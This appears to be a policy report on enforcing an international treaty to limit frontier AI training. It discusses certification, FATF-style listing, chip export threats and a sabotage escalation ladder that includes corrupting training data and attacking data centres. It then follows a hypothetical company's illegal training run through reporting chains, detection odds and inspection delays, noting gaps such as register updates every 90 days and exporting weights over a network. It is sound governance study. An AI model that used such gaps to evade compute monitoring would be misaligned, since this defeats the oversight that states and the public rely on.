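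Certification works only if most of the big markets take part, because an uncertified country can otherwise sell elsewhere. Customs officers would also need to know which goods involve AI, and nearly all goods soon will. Governments might use the scheme to protect their own industries, and excluded countries might form a rival bloc. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so it would do little to restrain a military programme.

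Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes a scheme similar to certification. As *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes it, members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and jointly restrict non-members' access to essential inputs. Sharing the benefits gives poorer countries a reason to join and makes exclusion a heavier penalty, because they have more to lose.

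### The money-laundering model

In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes modeling AI enforcement on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989. She thinks nuclear arms control is the wrong model because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world. Under her proposal, independent panels would assess companies and states by results rather than by technical procedures that soon go out of date. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, and the rest would face increasingly serious consequences.

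FATF has no legal power to make a country change its laws. It sends experts to assess each member, then puts countries with serious failings on a public "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list". *No Country for Dirty Money* (2025) notes that listed countries can lose foreign investment and links to foreign banks, and that the IMF and World Bank may make aid conditional on meeting the standards. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in an IMF working paper (2021) that grey-listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

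Much of that pressure comes from banks, which avoid listed countries because they fear fines and extra checks. Cloud companies, chip makers and insurers could avoid countries on an AI list in the same way, even if no treaty required them to.

The FATF model's weakness is its leniency toward powerful countries. In 2016 FATF gave the United States the lowest possible mark for failing to identify the real owners of companies, but never put it on the grey list. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but resisted Ukrainian requests to blacklist Russia. Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) Is a Model for the G7* adds that critics find the system slow to respond to new kinds of crime, and that its periodic assessments do not transfer easily to AI safety. An illegal training run might take only a month, so it could start and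 finish between assessments, which have come about once a decade.

In a later article, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing more and more AI research by itself or an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, both sides would slow or pause specified work. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect and wants cheating to be "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly", which restates the model above in words. But a government that wanted to continue could dispute such signs for months, which would be harder with a compute limit.

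### Threatening China's supply of chips

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. It says the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China, so that a mutual deal becomes the better option. The obvious way to do that is to restrict China's computing power. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calls export controls the biggest single constraint on China's AI development. It also says that China distrusts arms control and has a poor record of keeping its commitments.

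A threat to cut off chips works only on a country that would otherwise get them. The United States already restricts many of its best chips, and it tightened its rules three days before the Shenzhen summit in November. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers of certain chips need more safeguards. According to Rhodium Group, the rule also closes the loophole through which Chinese developers rented American computing power in data centres abroad. If these controls stay in force whether or not China complies with the treaty, they will not deter it from cheating.

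Washington would have to offer relief in return for a halt and be ready to withdraw it. But China would keep any chips it had received if the deal collapsed. Letting China rent computing power in American-run data centres would be safer, since the operator could cut off access within minutes. China might see that as too much dependence on a rival. Its internet regulator has already told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, as ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reported in 2025.

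Cutting off a country's chips also weakens the threat of doing so again, because the country tries harder to make its own. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that the American controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, used this argument against tighter controls and wanted to keep China dependent on American chips. Dependence makes a later threat stronger, but selling the chips gives China more computing power now. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, think the current policy has the disadvantages of both approaches, because key technology leaks to China while American firms have less incentive to invest.

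China can retaliate against US pressure by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals used in magnets, motors and many electronics. ChinaFile lists such restrictions among the unresolved disputes of 2025. A US threat may also confirm Chinese suspicions about the treaty. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think that both the Americans who want to slow AI and those who refuse to stop aim to contain China. China would find it easier to accept a penalty that the treaty imposed equally on both countries. Such a penalty would be credible only if China had its own way to hurt the United States, and its control of rare earths may be the best one it has.

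### Escalation and sabotage

Enforcement under the MIRI draft starts with diplomacy, visa bans and economic sanctions. If those fail, Scher and colleagues would let countries use other means to disrupt or slow a project aimed at superintelligence. Under Article II, the parties would assume that any unauthorised development above the limits had that aim. They would not have to argue about motives, but a university that miscounted the compute used in a training run could trigger the same procedure as a secret military project. Article I commits the parties to settle disputes in a way that minimises unnecessary "Protective Actions", which will matter a good deal in such cases.

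Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification and political will would stop a rogue state. Their one stated worry is that, because the draft treaty lets existing chips stay in use, a state that decided to cheat could reach a dangerous result before others could respond. If the members dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others ample time to respond, but the world would lose most of today's AI services. The draft also assumes that the United States and China would act together. If one of them cheated, the coalition would turn into a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

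*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Without the threat of force, they write, states will break their treaties. They think this threat already exists between rivals and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI must expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds.

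Their ladder of escalation has five steps:

1. spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings;
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
4. physical attacks on those sites;
5. wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

In the simple model, sabotage removes the gain from a breach, so it can deter even a country that makes all its own chips. It works only if the attacker finds the project in time and can reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider bunkers impractical, since an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Their argument holds for the giant projects they have in mind, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only a thousand chips for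 a month, and these would fit in an existing tunnel or basement. Sabotage is therefore a possible response to a race for superintelligence, but it is poorly suited to ordinary breaches of a low limit.

Several conditions would make such a standoff less dangerous. Each side should know the steps of escalation in advance, so that it does not mistake a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. Governments should build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections to distinguish threatening projects from everyday services. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest joint off-switches. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

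International law is a serious obstacle to sabotaging or bombing a violator's data centres. A state must normally demand compliance before it takes countermeasures, and secret sabotage skips that step. Bombing a data centre would violate the UN Charter's ban on force unless the Security Council authorised it or the attacker could claim self-defence. Few governments would accept that claim against a state that had only trained a model. A treaty could make some disruption lawful by consent, for example if each party agreed beforehand that the other might switch off a cluster after a confirmed violation, but it could not easily make missile strikes lawful in this way.

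Iran's nuclear programme shows that sabotage may achieve little and that military attacks can make verification harder. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich far more uranium. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The inspectors left within weeks and could no longer verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

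## One violation followed from company to treaty body

Suppose a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted is in force, and an invented company called Tarn breaks it. Tarn's country has joined the treaty and has a regulator that licenses AI developers, but it has no seat on the Executive Council. Tarn owns 2,000 H100 chips in a data centre that it has declared as a site for running existing models. It starts to train a new model there with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit. The industry minister, who wants a national champion, has told Tarn's chief executive over dinner that nobody will make trouble, but has put nothing in writing.

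At 40% of their peak speed, the chips pass the limit on day 15 and finish the run on day 73. For other states to stop the run through official channels, the news has to pass through five handovers in about eight weeks: from an engineer to Tarn's safety committee, then to the regulator, the ministry, the treaty body and finally the other states.

### What it means to answer to someone

The Dutch public administration scholar Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, an auditor or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not impose sanctions, but they have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Publishing data is not enough, since no particular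 forum has to examine it. By this definition, the publication Plan A demands of AI companies would not make them accountable until somebody had the job of reading it and the power to respond.

Bovens draws on the political scientist Kaare Strøm, who described parliamentary democracy as a chain of delegation. Voters delegate power to parliament, parliament to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs the other way, so everyone in the middle is a forum for the people below and an actor before the people above. Only the voters and the most junior officials have a single role.

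A moratorium has a similar chain but no equivalent of voters at the top. The states that finally judge the evidence are the same states whose companies might be cheating. In Tarn's case, the minister in the middle of the chain also wants the violation to happen. Tarn could be accountable to the minister, answering every question asked, and still be training an illegal model.

### The five handovers

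On day 16, an engineer notices that the cluster's running total has passed 10²⁴ FLOP. The safety committee needs to know that total, when the job started, how it was labelled and who approved it. The engineer's manager would rather the committee didn't find out, because the manager labelled the job as customer service and the whole team owns shares. Compliance staff who read the chip logs and power meters themselves could find the run without the engineer's help.

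If the committee learns of the run, it should send the regulator a notice of the breach, the raw logs and the location of the model's weights. Tarn might lose its licence for the breach, and its executives believe the government is on their side, so reporting looks risky and pointless to them. An auditor appointed by the regulator could report the run if they don't. The electricity supplier's records could also help reveal it, because training keeps chips near full load day and night, while the load from serving customers rises and falls.

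The regulator then has to give the ministry its finding and evidence, and ask the government to notify the treaty body. The regulator's head may lose the post for doing so, which is a common danger of regulatory capture. Bovens describes a "problem of many eyes", in which an organisation answers to several forums that judge it by different standards. Tarn is judged on operations by the regulator and on jobs and prestige by the ministry, which outranks the regulator. But ministries in the same government usually have different interests. The foreign ministry would have to explain the violation abroad, so it has good reason to want the run stopped early. A law requiring the regulator to copy such findings to the foreign ministry and a parliamentary committee would let it bypass the industry minister.

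Under the draft treaty, the government must halt the run and report it. The minister gains by reporting nothing, or by reporting something true but incomplete, such as that a data centre misclassified some of its work and has corrected the error. The treaty's chip register would not reveal the run. States update it every 90 days, so a 73-day run can begin and end between two updates, and it does not record what the chips compute. The treaty body would need another source, such as inspectors, foreign intelligence or Tarn's own staff. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, has the treaty body keep a confidential channel through which employees, suppliers and public officials can report, anonymously if they choose. It also counts mistreating an informant as a violation in itself and has member states offer asylum to informants and their families.

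Once the treaty body has a case, the other states need evidence they can examine for themselves, because few would impose penalties based on a summary alone. The Executive Council appoints the body's Director-General for four years, can renew the term once and can end it early, and the council's members pay for the whole organisation. If one of them wants closer ties with Tarn's government, the Director-General may prefer to wait. Intelligence agencies may also withhold what they know, or forbid the treaty body to share it, to protect their sources.

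Scher and colleagues deal with much of this by requiring the treaty body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. That would work well against Tarn, but if an American or Chinese engineer reported a laboratory at home, the report would go straight to the government the engineer was accusing. The draft protects informants' identities, but in a team of a dozen people the details of a report could easily reveal who wrote it. The treaty should let the body withhold such a report from the accused state. The draft also doesn't guarantee any other party the same access, so Tarn's neighbours would depend on the United States and China to share the evidence.

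### Many hands

Suppose inspectors catch Tarn on day 40. The engineer who launched the job used a standard template. A manager chose the label, an executive approved the electricity bill, an official accepted the site's classification, and the minister only made a remark at dinner. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands, meaning that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

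Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) rejects several excuses that Tarn's staff and their allies would offer. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because every possible replacement could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible. Ignorance does not excuse people who chose not to know or who were negligent. Investigators need only show that mistakes of that kind were likely enough for a competent person to guard against them, even if the executive did not foresee the particular act. A minister who encouraged Tarn and then took care never to ask what its chips were being used for could not use ignorance as an excuse.

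It also helps to describe the wrong narrowly. Even if nobody at Tarn caused the whole treaty breach, one manager labelled a training job as customer service, and one official accepted the label without opening the logs.

Investigators often avoid such detail for political reasons. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately blaming no individuals. One of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have split the commission. The commission instead wrote of a "failure of imagination", which gave reformers little idea whose job to change. A treaty body investigating Tarn would be under similar pressure, and a finding of poor coordination would suit the industry minister.

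Thompson proposes appointing named overseers in advance, who would answer for how the organisation works and for correcting its faults. Under a moratorium, one official could be responsible for ensuring that every suspected breach reached the treaty body within a set time. If a report disappeared, investigators would know whom to question, even if dozens of people had handled it. Thompson admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more of them. Overseers also need both independence and inside knowledge, but they often get that knowledge by befriending the people they oversee, which can weaken their independence. In Tarn's country, the overseer would have to be someone the industry minister could not dismiss.

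### Layers and links

Adding another institution to this system could make it stronger or weaker, depending on whether it is a layer or a link. A layer can discover a violation and raise the alarm by itself, while a link only passes on what others have found.

Suppose, for illustration, that Tarn's compliance staff have a 0.6 chance of noticing a violation, the regulator 0.7, and foreign inspectors 0.5, each independently of the others. The probability that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, so at least one of them notices 94% of the time.

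Now suppose the same figures are the chances that each institution passes the case on to the next. The case gets through only if all three pass it on, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21. The system now works 21% of the time, although the institutions are no worse than before.

A body that looks like a separate layer of oversight may only pass on what others find. If Tarn's staff can tell only the regulator, and the regulator passes on 70% of what they report, their discoveries reach the treaty body 42% of the time. If there are also separate inspectors, the treaty body learns of 71% of violations, not counting any the regulator finds itself.

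| Arrangement | Ordinary violation | Violation with state protection |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, each able to raise the alarm | 94% | 50% |
| Company reports through the regulator, inspectors work separately | 71% | 50% |
| Three links in a chain | 21% | 0% |

The right-hand column shows what happens when the government protects the company. The minister tells the regulator to look elsewhere and Tarn's compliance staff learn not to ask questions, so the probabilities for the regulator and the company both fall to zero. Of the layers, only the inspectors still work, and the chain fails completely. The 94% figure assumed that the three bodies would fail independently, but one minister can quickly disable two of them. Even 50% may be too high, since a hostile government can also obstruct the inspectors.

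The average detection rate would hide this weakness. If 100 of 300 violations had state protection, a system with three layers would miss 12 of the 200 ordinary violations and 50 of the protected ones. It would catch 79% overall, but about four-fifths of the violations it missed would be ones that a government was protecting. Those would probably also be the most dangerous, because a government can supply money, chips and secrecy.

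A fourth layer therefore helps most if the government cannot silence it. A national auditor with a 60% chance of noticing a violation would raise detection of ordinary violations from 94% to almost 98%, but would not help detect protected violations if the minister could silence the auditor too. Foreign intelligence with a 40% chance of noticing would raise detection of protected violations from 50% to 70%.

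When a report must pass through many handovers, each one has to be extremely reliable. Tarn's case has five, so if each worked 90% of the time, the news would reach the other states 59% of the time. To match the three layers' 94%, each handover would have to work almost 99% of the time, which is hard to achieve when the people responsible for reporting lose by doing it.

### The speed of the chain

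Other states may learn of a violation early and still act too late. In August 2002 exiled opponents of Iran's government, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, disclosed two secret construction sites: a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Commercial satellite photographs confirmed both sites that December, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Milestones*. The news came from outside the official chain, which then took more than four years to produce UN sanctions. Nikou, in *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, gives the main dates:

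| Date | Step | Months since exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2002 | Exiles reveal Natanz and Arak | 0 |
| 19 June 2003 | The IAEA reports that Iran should have been more forthcoming | 10 |
| 24 September 2005 | The IAEA finds Iran in non-compliance | 37 |
| 4 February 2006 | The IAEA votes to report Iran to the UN Security Council | 42 |
| 31 July 2006 | The council demands that Iran stop enrichment within a month, without sanctions | 48 |
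| 23 December 2006 | The council imposes sanctions | 52 |

Tarn could complete about 22 training runs, one after another, in those 52 months.

The comparison is a little unfair to the diplomats, because most of the delay came during the European negotiations, in which Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in October 2003 and again in November 2004. A slow process can be worthwhile if the dangerous work stops in the meantime. Building an enrichment plant and making bomb material also take years, so Iran had no weapon when the sanctions arrived. Tarn would have a finished model and could hide copies before anyone agreed on a penalty.

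Escalating the case also reduced the inspectors' access. In November 2005, Iran's parliament approved a bill to end voluntary short-notice inspections if the IAEA referred the country to the Security Council. The referral came the following February, and Iran stopped allowing the inspections, which had been one source of evidence. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by making all inspections compulsory from the start, though a government could still refuse them.

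Scher and colleagues set much shorter deadlines. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days, half the maximum under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Once the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, other parties' officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, though this would not stop Tarn from sending the weights out over a network.

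If a foreign government complained about Tarn on day 20 and the council decided at once, inspectors could enter on day 26, with 47 days of training left. But the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision, and all its members must agree. A month of argument would leave the inspectors 17 days to stop the run. Two months would let Tarn finish. The accused state must also approve the inspection team, which could add further delay unless the parties have agreed on the list of inspectors beforehand.

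### Skipping a handover

Automatic triggers would save the most time. A meter on Tarn's cluster could alert the treaty body as soon as the chips began exchanging data as they do in training. The treaty could also set legal triggers, so that if a government had not explained itself within five days, an inspection would go ahead, or chip deliveries would stop, without a vote.

Governments will object that they would lose the right to judge the facts before the consequences took effect. False alarms make this a serious objection. If the treaty body checked 500 data centres once a day, and each check had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, it would get about 180 false alarms a year. No government would accept a cut in its chip supply each time. A sensible trigger would start with a light, reversible step, such as an immediate duty to hand over the logs, and would pause the suspected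 job only if the logs were missing or contradictory. People should still have to decide on any penalties.

Direct reporting would remove the ministry's control over what the treaty body learns. Tarn and the regulator would have to send their reports to the treaty body and the government at the same time. European nuclear operators already do something similar. Under the Euratom Treaty, they send their accounts of nuclear material directly to the European Commission, which has its own inspectors.

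The sovereignty objection is that a state should speak for its own companies, and that foreigners should not learn of a problem at Tarn before its own government has looked into it. Sending the regulator and the treaty body their copies at the same time would keep the government from being surprised. Protecting secrets is harder, although a report could be limited to the run's location, date and size. Euratom's members accepted direct reporting for civilian material but exempted material meant for defence. A similar exemption for AI would let a minister hide Tarn's run by giving Tarn a military contract. Direct reporting would also fail if Tarn and the regulator both kept quiet, so employees would need the same right to report.

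Standing inspectors would help most in a case like Tarn's because they would not depend on anyone in the country for information. The permanent auditors in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be American and Chinese. Inspectors with network access at Tarn's data centre could notice within days that the chips were training a model. They would still need to be able to report directly to the treaty body and have the right to order a pause, or the run would continue while they waited for the council.

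Many governments would see permanent foreign inspectors as an insult and an espionage risk, especially if the inspectors came from two powers that nobody inspected in return. The treaty could partly address this by placing inspectors in American and Chinese laboratories on the same terms and recruiting them from many countries. Rotating inspectors regularly would make the friendships that worry Thompson less likely, but some inside knowledge would be lost. Expelling the inspectors would at least be public and would warn other governments while the run was still under way.

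A government might accept inspectors in a commercial data centre but refuse them at an army base. Iran let the IAEA see only part of the Parchin military site in January 2005, and Nikou notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require Iran to admit inspectors to military bases. If Tarn had put its 2,000 chips on a military base, standing inspectors would have had no right to enter unless the AI treaty explicitly gave them one.
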